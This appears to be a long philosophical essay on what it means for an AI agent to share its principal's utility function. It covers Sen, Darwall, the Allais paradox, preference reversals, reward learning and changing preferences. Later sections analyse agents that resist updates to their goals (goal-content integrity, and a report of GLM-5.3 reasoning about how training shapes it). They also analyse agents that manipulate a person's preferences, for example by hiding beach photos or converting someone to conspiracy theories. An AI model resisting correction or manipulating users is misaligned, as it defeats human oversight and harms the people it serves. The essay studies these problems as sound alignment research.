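### Aiming at whatever she prefers

The satisfier needs a scale for comparing Ana's possible utility functions, which her preferences don't supply, even though it seems the natural choice for a robot that has yet to learn what she likes. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that she prefers coffee and 20 per cent sure that she prefers tea. If each possible function gives 1 to the favourite drink and 0 to the other, making coffee scores 0.8 and making tea scores 0.2. Multiplying the tea-lover's function by 10 changes none of the preferences it represents, but it raises the score for tea to 2, so the robot makes tea. As long as the robot doesn't know which function is Ana's, the choice of multiple can change which drink it makes, and none of her choices would reveal which multiple is right.

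The hot water in the table illustrates a more familiar worry, which is manipulation. A satisfier scores each world by the preferences Ana has in that world. If the robot persuades her to prefer hot water and then serves it, the outcome scores 1 under the satisfier but 0 under her original preferences. Manipulation is hard to forbid. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and open to influence, and that it is very hard to find a principled line between informing someone and manipulating them. An engineer could avoid rewarding the manipulation by tying the satisfier to Ana's current preferences. But that would make it a translated copy whose content the robot still has to learn, and the engineer would have to decide what the robot should do when Ana changes her mind on her own.

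### Preference is not welfare

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents only a person's preferences, so higher utility does not necessarily mean that she is better off. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) describes how economists came to conflate preference with welfare. They took a person's choices to reveal her preferences and defined her utility as a numerical representation of those preferences. By this definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, even a "raving altruist".

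A mother has enough food for one and prefers to go hungry so that her child can eat. Her utility function assigns 1 to the child eating and 0 to eating the meal herself, but these numbers don't establish that going hungry is good for her. It may be, on balance, if her child's hunger would make her more miserable than her own. Sen calls this sympathy, where concern for others directly affects one's own welfare. She may instead be acting from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which Sen explains the difference using torture. If knowing about it makes you sick, that is sympathy, but if you feel no worse off and are still ready to act because you think it is wrong, that is commitment. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

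Sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for the choice. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) shows that a committed choice can have any effect on the chooser's welfare, and can even be the option that maximises it. Sen's test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had not expected it to maximise her welfare. A mother acting from commitment would still feed her child without that expectation.

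Now suppose a robot hands out the meal and the mother will believe whatever it tells her. A translated copy or a satisfier gives the food to the child. A carer that measures the mother's welfare by how she feels does best by feeding the mother and telling her the child has eaten.

That carer's idea of welfare is crude, but the right one isn't obvious. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, imagines a writer who happily believes that his novel has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall concludes that to judge something good for a person is to judge that one should want it for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her.

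The principal's welfare can differ from what she values. If the two were the same, Darwall argues, self-sacrifice would be impossible except through weakness of will, because realising a value would be the same as benefiting from it. Parents also provide things for their children that will be useful only decades after the parents are dead. But he thinks helping someone realise her values is almost always a significant part of making her life go well, so an agent that pursues the principal's welfare and one that copies her utility function should usually act the same way.

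This definition can seem circular, since caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that care is a psychological state that we can recognise without defining it. For example, someone who cares about a friend in pain feels sad for her, whereas merely wishing her well would explain only disappointment. A more practical problem for an engineer is that the definition depends on what a caring person should want, and the robot needs a source for this other than Ana's utility function.

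### Which one to build

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies preference matching as one of the assumptions behind most current work. On this view, an agent aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Much of the view's moral appeal comes from autonomy. A smoker who knows the risks and enjoys her cigarettes is entitled to them, and an agent that hides the packet for the sake of her welfare treats her like a child. If the agent instead aims to satisfy her preferences, she can also correct it by complaining, because her complaint is evidence of what she prefers. An agent that pursues her welfare could treat the same complaint as a withdrawal symptom.

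Many smokers buy cigarettes every day and wish they didn't want them. Sen proposed that people rank their own preference rankings, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more. A robot that learns only from a reluctant smoker's purchases will keep supplying her with cigarettes. Sen warned that observing choices is not enough to detect commitment, and that introspection and discussion are also needed. For a robot, that presumably means asking her. If it asks, it can act on her wish to stop without any theory of welfare.

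Autonomy is also not a straightforward argument for preference matching. Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) describes Natasha, who has decided after careful thought to go out for the evening. Self-appointed guardians of society could wrong her by forcing her to stay in or by ordering her to go out. In the second case she does what she wanted but loses the freedom to decide. A robot whose utility function assigns 1 to Natasha going out would still count that evening as a complete success. To protect her freedom, the function must also account for whether she made the choice herself, and a record of where she spends her evenings won't show how much that matters to her.

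People want things that are bad for them, which is a reason to build an agent that pursues their welfare instead. But mistakes about facts don't add to that reason. If Ana asks for milk in her coffee without knowing that the milk has gone off, a robot with her utility function and better information leaves it out, because she doesn't want to be ill.

Darwall's example of depression is much harder for preference matching. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him but still prefer isolation and sleep because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. He isn't missing any fact that the robot could supply, and he may not wish he wanted something else. Darwall adds that someone who loathes himself might even treat the benefit as a reason to stay at home. An agent that only satisfied the man's preferences would help him isolate himself, which is hard to call good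 service.

But a carer that maximises his welfare would drag him out of the house whenever that worked better than asking. A human friend can want something for him and still leave the decision to him. To get the same restraint from a maximiser, the engineer has to put respect for his choices into the objective, which makes it depend on his preferences again. The carer would also overrule the hungry mother for her own good, which few people would want. An engineer could make it care about the child as well, but it would then be pursuing the engineer's view of what matters rather than the mother's welfare. For adults who can decide for themselves, most liberal views seem to favour following preferences and confining concern for welfare to advice.

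Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate, rather than copy the principal's utility function or pursue the principal's welfare. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what matching preferences means when they change or conflict across contexts. An assistant that met the negotiated standards might well fetch the cigarettes and mention the risks.

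### Which agents share her utility function

Utility equivalence requires both functions to cover the same outcomes, so outcomes must be described neutrally, naming Ana and the robot and never using "I". The descriptions can still include who made a decision and what Ana prefers. The translated copy then satisfies the definition by construction, since v(w) = u(w, Ana), with a = 1 and b = 0. The objective that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot is of this kind, because their model treats the human's tastes as a fixed parameter.

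A literal copy of the principal's utility function satisfies the definition only when it makes no difference whom "I" refers to. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. A robot could copy the crusader's desire word for word and be aligned with him. If it copied the snob's, it would want to live in a better part of town itself, rather than want the snob to live there.

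The satisfier matches Ana only across worlds in which she keeps her current preferences. If the outcomes include a world where she has learned to like hot water, its utility function and hers can rank them differently. The carer would match Ana only if she wanted nothing except her own welfare, which Darwall calls "virtually unimaginable". When the meal would do the mother more good than seeing her child fed, the carer ranks those two outcomes in the opposite order from hers. The strict definition therefore counts that carer as misaligned and the robot that lets her go hungry as aligned.

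## Does a human principal have a utility function to match?

Ana's robot could copy her utility function only because the example gave her one. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a real principal has a utility function if and only if her preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, and many people's preferences seem to violate independence or completeness. The theorem also assumes that she has a single set of preferences that doesn't depend on how someone asks about them. Even if her preferences meet all these conditions, an engineer still has to find out what the function is.

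### Independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a well-known version in 1979, in which 72 people answered each problem. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
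| Problem 1 | A: 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Problem 2 | C: 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| | D: 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Sixty-one per cent chose both B and C. Suppose one of these people has a utility function u, and set u(0) = 0, which we can do because adding a constant changes no choice. Preferring B to A means that

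u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). But preferring C to D means 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400). No function can satisfy both inequalities, so this person has no utility function over these sums.

This person's choices violate the independence axiom, which says that changing a part shared by both options should not affect which one she prefers. Both options in Problem 1 include a 66 per cent chance of 2,400. Replacing it with a 66 per cent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. An engineer who wants to build an agent for her cannot give it a utility function that fits both answers, because the first implies that 2,400 is worth more than 33/34 of what 2,500 is worth, and the second implies that it is worth less.

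Perhaps the problems describe the outcomes too coarsely. Someone who chooses A and gets nothing has given up a certain 2,400 and will regret it, whereas someone who chooses C and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose 2,500 is worth 1 to her, 2,400 is worth 0.96, and getting nothing under C or D is worth 0. If regret makes getting nothing under A worth less than −0.36, she can consistently prefer B to A and C to D. But her utility function now depends on which options she turned down. And if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make almost any set of choices consistent with the axioms, so we learn very little about a person from the fact that she has a utility function.

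*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the Allais pattern fragile. The pattern tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem. Under some other conditions it tends to reverse.

People's choices can depart further from expected utility when more real money is at stake, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to delegate important decisions. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) gave students in Nairobi choices with a top prize of 50,000 Kenyan shillings, about four months' income for the average participant. Other students faced the same choices with prizes a hundred times smaller. Departures from expected utility were more common at the higher stakes.

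Some violations don't look like mistakes. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit on an average can break independence. Many budgets and safety targets have this form. Suppose the manager of a taxi fleet wants the fastest service that uses no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. A fast schedule uses 12 units and a slow one uses 8, so she prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the taxis run or stay parked, and parked taxis use 2 units. The fast schedule then averages 7 units and the slow one 5, so both are within the limit and she prefers the fast one. Mixing each schedule with the same third option has reversed her preference.

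### Asking the same question in two ways

A principal whose choices all satisfied the axioms might still rank the same options differently when asked a different kind of question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one.

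Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The reverse mistake, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the result, since students who reversed had rated their original preferences just as strong as the other students had rated theirs.

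Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Suppose each student has one true ranking of a pair of bets and sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. If p is the probability that the true ranking puts the safe bet first, the results of their three experiments would require p(1 − p) to be at least 0.27, but it can never be more than 0.25.

In the last of these experiments, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after careful instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals outside the laboratory too, in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972).

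Their explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One student said his valuation of the long shot changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function ranks bets the same way regardless of how someone is asked about them. If one engineer asks Ana to price two bets and another asks her to choose between them, they may build agents that rank the bets in opposite orders, and each engineer could fairly claim to have copied what she told them. Preferences that change over the years are a separate problem.

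### Completeness

Sometimes a principal neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, which violates completeness. Suppose the owner has sold her house and is deciding between a cottage by the sea and a flat near her sister. She has visited both and thought about it for weeks, and she doesn't prefer either. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one of them would make her prefer it. The seller then takes £1,000 off the cottage, which she considers an improvement, but she is as torn as before, so she wasn't indifferent.

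This is the small-improvement argument. A sceptic can reply that she has a preference she hasn't discovered yet, which would explain her hesitation equally well. That is plausible after one viewing. But if no further fact or reflection would settle the matter, it is hard to see what the hidden preference would consist of.

Decision theory does not require completeness. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that a person whose preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms still has a weaker kind of utility function. If she prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility, but X can also have the higher expected utility when she has no preference between them. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent her preferences exactly, using a set of utility functions instead of one. She finds X at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at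 least as high an expected utility as Y.

For the house buyer, two functions might be enough, one that stresses the sea and one that stresses family:

| | Sea function | Family function |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage at full price | 10 | 4 |
| Cottage with £1,000 off | 11 | 5 |
| Flat | 4 | 10 |

Both functions rank the cheaper cottage above the full-price one, so she prefers it. One function ranks both cottages above the flat and the other ranks the flat above both cottages, so she has no preference between the flat and either cottage.

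An agent could match a set of utility functions by having the same set as the principal, up to changes that don't affect her preferences. It would then be torn between the same options as she is, and would need a further rule for what to do in those cases, such as asking her. Or the agent could have a single function that respects every preference she does have. Any weighted average of her two functions would do this, as long as both weights are positive.

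But the agent's choice depends on the weights. With equal weights, the cheaper cottage scores 8 and the flat scores 7, so the agent buys the cottage. With 60 per cent of the weight on the family function, the cottage scores 7.4 and the flat scores 7.6, so the agent buys the flat. Neither agent has gone against anything she prefers, yet they disagree about where she should live. Under the original definition this couldn't happen, because two agents that both matched her function would match each other. I would be reluctant to call either fully aligned.

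### What behaviour can reveal

Suppose the principal does have a utility function. The engineer might try to infer it from the principal's behaviour, but that depends on her biases as well as her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate the two by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included, and the engineer sees only that behaviour.

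Ana makes coffee every morning. She may want coffee and be good at getting what she wants, hate coffee and reliably do the worst thing for herself, or not care and make it out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a rule for turning reward functions into behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching Ana in more situations won't necessarily help, because each account can also fit what she does in those.

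Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both takes only a few extra symbols, so "she hates coffee and defeats herself" is about as simple as "she wants coffee and succeeds". Another very simple explanation is that Ana is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, which would mean she has never made a mistake.

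The true account is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to explain, for example, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the comparison of program lengths assumes a reasonable programming language, but the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on either.

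People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. An engineer has to build in similar assumptions.

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, like the judge who errs more often when two options are close. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If Ana chooses coffee four times as often as tea, the gap between their Q values is (ln 4)/β, or about 1.39/β.

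*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that, under this model, unlimited data determine the reward function up to potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states. The engineer can therefore recover Ana's whole ordering of policies in that environment. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because they allow any planner, while the theorem assumes that the engineer already knows the right one.

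The engineer can even get β wrong without changing the ranking of policies, because halving it just doubles every gap. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only error in the model that is always harmless. A slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can break a match between two reward functions, and it can also spoil the inference. In the worst case, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the inferred function is almost unrelated to the true one. Restricting the possible reward functions in advance might help, but published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal, so we can't expect an exact match.

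Noise is also the wrong model for many human errors. Random mistakes should go in both directions, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's students consistently overpriced the long shots. A system that treated their prices as noisy reports of their preferences would grow increasingly confident that they preferred long shots, although the same students had chosen the safe bets.

### Would a rational principal have one?

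Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing between having a goal and pursuing it well. Their theorem on cumulative reward sets five conditions on preferences, but doesn't require anyone to act on those preferences competently. It also covers a designer who judges a machine by her own observations, which may include more than the machine observes.

This answers some of the evidence. Someone who wants to save money but keeps forgetting to cancel a subscription may have a consistent goal. But the students who priced bets gave inconsistent answers when trying to say what the bets were worth to them, which is different from failing to pursue a goal.

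A stronger reply is that having inconsistent preferences makes people worse off, so they have reason to change them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this argument on their own subjects. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $3.90. The student now has neither bet and is $1.10 poorer, and the experimenter can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed some of their answers after a little persuasion, three changed them only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change any.

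A money pump also works against the Allais pattern. Someone who holds D pays a trader a small fee to swap it for C. A draw then leaves her with nothing 66 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she has a 33/34 chance of 2,500, and the trader offers her a certain 2,400 instead. If she now prefers certainty, she pays another fee to swap back, and has paid twice for what she had at the start. If she prefers the gamble, the trader can use Problem 1 instead. She pays to swap A for B, and if the draw doesn't give her 2,400 straight away, she pays again to return to the gamble.

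She can escape by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Defenders of the independence axiom reply that once the draw is over, what might have happened should no longer affect her choice. That claim is close to the axiom itself, so anyone who doubts the axiom can also doubt the reply.

The money pump for the completeness axiom starts with the house buyer holding the cheaper cottage. She swaps it for the flat, since she has no preference between them, and then swaps the flat for the cottage at full price, for the same reason. She is now £1,000 worse off. Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This policy forbids the last swap, and it never makes her act against her preferences, because she has none between the flat and the full-price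 cottage. Thornley adds that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only whose preferences a utility function can represent, not that anyone who breaks the axioms will lose money.

Thornley's policy protects her from that pump, but she may still miss out on gains. Suppose she will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would add 10 on the sea function and take 1 off the family function, and the other would do the reverse. Neither offer alone improves both functions, so she might reject whichever one she gets. But a plan to accept either offer has an expected gain of 4.5 on each function. To be sure of getting all such gains, she would have to trade the two functions off consistently, which amounts to having a single utility function. Even then, the argument doesn't determine which weights she should use.

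At best, every argument of this kind shows that a rational principal would have some utility function, but an engineer needs to know which one. A natural proposal is to match the principal's idealised preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts, thought carefully and removed the inconsistencies. This deals well with mistakes she would be glad to correct, but there is often more than one way to correct them. Someone with the Allais pattern could change her first answer or her second. One change makes the value of 2,400 more than 33/34 of the value of 2,500, and the other makes it less.

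People also differ over whether there is anything to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which subjects disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people's idealised preferences depend on which argument they hear, those preferences partly reflect whoever chose the argument. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that a rough method of pricing bets might be quite sensible, since it saves effort and the world is not usually designed to exploit it. A principal who agreed might not want her agent to act on a more consistent version of her preferences.

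### Starting from values instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and they think these difficulties come from treating preferences as the starting point. The house buyer values the sea and her family, and may never have needed to weigh one against the other. If an engineer insists on a number for each home, she can produce one, but it may not have existed before he asked. The number also leaves out why she wants the flat, which an adviser would need to know if her sister announced plans to move away.

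They suggest several replacements for a single utility function. An agent could represent a person's preferences with ranges or several numbers per option, which leaves room for values she hasn't weighed against each other. It could model people as making good use of limited time and attention, which would explain many biases better than random noise does. It could also learn what people mean by words like "fair" or "kind" and how they apply them when deciding.

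They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale. A navigation app that weighs travel time against tolls may need nothing more. They intend their standard of the good assistant for general-purpose systems, and a system with a more limited job should meet that job's standards. An estate agent who followed such standards could help the house buyer without knowing whether she prefers the cottage or the flat. He would check the cottage for damp, negotiate on both homes, tell her what he found and leave the choice to her.

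Most of the evidence against a human utility function doesn't count against this target, because the target doesn't require one. But it doesn't cover every case, as utility equivalence promised to, because the standards of a job can be vague or conflict. If both sellers want an answer by noon and the owner can't be reached, the estate agent may not be able to work out from his professional standards whether to let the cottage go.

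## What should happen to the agent's copy when the principal's preferences change?

The formula v = au + b has no variable for time. An agent can satisfy it today and fail it next year without changing, because the principal's preferences have changed. An engineer who gives a robot Ana's utility function must therefore decide what the robot should do once hers changes.

### An agent with last year's preferences

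A frozen copy is a copy of the principal's utility function that is never updated. Suppose Ana's robot books her summer holidays. This year she values a week in the mountains at 10 and a week by the sea at 0, and next year she will value them the other way round. The robot gets its copy this January and books the mountains this summer, which suits her. Next summer it books the mountains again, which has a value of 10 under the robot's function and 0 under hers. If u is her function next year, the robot's is 10 − u. This has the form au + b, but a is −1, so the robot ranks her options in reverse order.

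Suppose an engineer offers to replace the copy next January. The robot compares the two futures using the function it has now. With the update, Ana goes to the mountains and then to the sea, which scores 10 + 0 = 10. Without it, she goes to the mountains twice, which scores 20. The robot therefore gains 10 by blocking the update and would give up any amount of utility below 10 to do so.

The robot may also gain by stopping Ana's preferences from changing. Suppose nobody can update the robot, but there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana will notice next year's booking and switch to the sea. The robot then expects a utility of only 7 from next summer, and keeping her fond of the mountains would raise that by 3. It might therefore hide her friends' photographs of the beach. If she couldn't change the booking, the robot would have no reason to influence her preferences, because its utility function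 counts only weeks in the mountains.

A principal can change her mind without the agent needing a new copy of her utility function. If Ana wants the sea next year because she has hurt her knee, her utility function may not have changed. A function over detailed enough outcomes can favour the mountains when her knee is healthy and the sea when it isn't, and a frozen copy of that function would book the right holiday in both cases. But current methods of learning what people want don't separate lasting tastes from moods, hunger, mistaken beliefs and everything else that affects a person's judgement, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A frozen copy may therefore preserve the effects of a brief mood or a mistaken belief that Ana had when the copy was made.

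### Why an agent would resist an update

The robot's reason for blocking the update also applies to preferences that have nothing to do with holidays. Let v be an agent's present utility function and w the proposed replacement. The agent will do what is best according to w if it accepts the update, and what is best according to v if it doesn't. An agent that judges the update by v therefore never gains by accepting it, and loses whenever w would lead it to do something that v ranks lower.

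Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, listed protecting one's utility function among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this drive goal-content integrity. He considered it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can duplicate itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal. He limited the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, so Ana's robot would still readily change its mind about which mountain hotel to book.

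The argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the update, sees the update coming and can do something about it. A robot that valued only this summer's holiday would let the engineer do as he liked. It also assumes that an agent's goals matter only because of what the agent will do with them. Bostrom allows four exceptions:

- Other people may see the agent's goals and respond to them. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its bargains as a final goal, and let others verify that it has.
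- Other people may care what the agent's goals are. If Ana would scrap a robot that refused an update and book the sea herself, refusing would gain the robot nothing.
- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of a utility function may cost a lot to store and hardly ever affect a decision, in which case the agent may do better to delete it.

Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Someone may also decide to have a child, expecting to love the child in a way she can't yet feel.

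The second exception protects Ana only while she can scrap the robot. The third looks more useful to an engineer, who could make accepting updates one of the robot's final goals, but it is hard to give this goal the right weight. Blocking the update gains the robot 10, so a bonus of 9 for accepting is too small. With a bonus of 11, an update brings the total to 21 instead of 20, so the robot gains by causing updates, perhaps by making the mountains less appealing to Ana. With a bonus of exactly 10, the robot is indifferent to being updated and has no reason to report that the update system has broken. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the general problem of constructing goals that accept updates.

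An agent that wants to protect its goals from training has to consider how training will change it, and at least one recent language model sometimes does. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI safety lab Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that, in transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For instance, it considered that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. Nobody had tried to elicit this, and the tests didn't mention training. The model appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit came from the model's attempts to work out how it was being scored. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals behave well during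 training so that its goals survive. The transcripts show that a model can reason about how training will change it, which goal-content integrity requires, but they don't establish that GLM-5.3 has a stable utility function to protect.

### An agent that follows her current preferences

The obvious alternative is to keep the copy up to date. A tracker scores each summer by the preferences Ana has that summer, so a change in her tastes doesn't set the robot against her. But the robot can now raise its score by changing her tastes, as the satisfier could by persuading her to prefer hot water.

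Suppose seaside cottages are scarce, and the robot has only a 60 per cent chance of finding one next summer. If it lets Ana's tastes change, it expects a total of 10 + 6 = 16 over the two years. If it keeps her fond of the mountains, where there is always room, it gets 20. So the tracker, like the frozen robot, has a reason to hide the beach photographs, and in this example its reason is slightly stronger. It might do better still by persuading her to prefer a week at home on her sofa. If she came to value that at 15, the total would be 25.

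The 15 is suspect because her preferences don't supply a scale for comparing utilities across years, just as they didn't supply one for the satisfier. An engineer could rescale each year's function so that her favourite option gets 10 and her least favourite gets 0. The sofa would then bring the total to 20, which is still more than 16. Rescaling stops the robot from gaining by making her wants more intense, but the robot can still gain by making them easier to meet.

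### Putting preferences inside the model

Carroll and colleagues model this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the state changes but the reward function doesn't. Here the person's cognitive state, θ, changes too. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Taking action a in state s and cognitive state θ leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have several different rewards, and the model doesn't specify which of them counts.

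Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He scores being shown them at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a believer. The natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best according to both, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

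Treating Bob's beliefs as part of the state wouldn't help, because a single reward function would have to assign a number to showing him conspiracy theories when he believes them. Whoever picked that number would be deciding whether to follow his preferences as a believer or as a non-believer.

One natural choice is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. This is the tracker, whose objective Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total returns to 0 after two steps and reaches 100 after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average reward after the change would be higher than the best available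 without it, real-time reward favours the change whenever the system plans far enough ahead, because a permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to having this objective.

One option is to score every step by the preferences Bob ends up with, since people may judge best in hindsight. The system then converts him even if it has only one step, because as a believer he approves of his conversion. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar to scoring by final preferences, and suggest it may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

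In this model, a frozen copy scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, the system keeps him one and draws him back if he loses his faith. Retraining the system from time to time may not free him, since he will tell the designers that he likes things as they are.

Acting on a frozen copy of a person's preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant with a copy of that ambition pushes him into poetry. He then hates the life, valuing it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the function it copied assigns a high value to his being a poet.

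They compare five further notions of alignment, most of which try to prevent unwanted influence:

| Notion | What it asks of the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Satisfy present preferences, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Natural shifts | Satisfy the preferences the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
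| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy present preferences without altering how they would have developed | Often leaves nothing to do |
| Privileged reward | Satisfy the one set of preferences that the designer thinks correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing that any of the person's possible reward functions ranks below inaction | Leaves only inaction in Bob's case |

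Clickbait is their example of influence that pays off immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose the misleading headline, while one that plans further ahead may not. A short horizon that removes the system's reason to convert Bob can therefore give it a reason to mislead readers, so no horizon is safe in every case.

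ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the most careful of the eight. It allows influence as long as the result is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it then rules out any that could be replaced by another that is better under some of these functions and no worse under the rest. The same kind of unanimity represented the house buyer's incomplete preferences. Suppose that, left to herself, Ana would toss a coin between the mountains and the sea next summer. That has an expected value of 5 under both this year's function and next year's. Booking the mountains would score 10 under this year's function but 0 under next year's, so the robot may not do it, and booking the sea fails in the same way. The robot could still get her a discount on whichever trip the coin toss selected, if the saving is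 an improvement under both functions. It would do her no harm, but it would be much less useful than she wanted.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their analysis assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. If the example involved piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would want the system to go ahead. No formula that uses only the numbers can permit the lessons and rule out the conspiracy theories, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

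### Limits instead of neutrality

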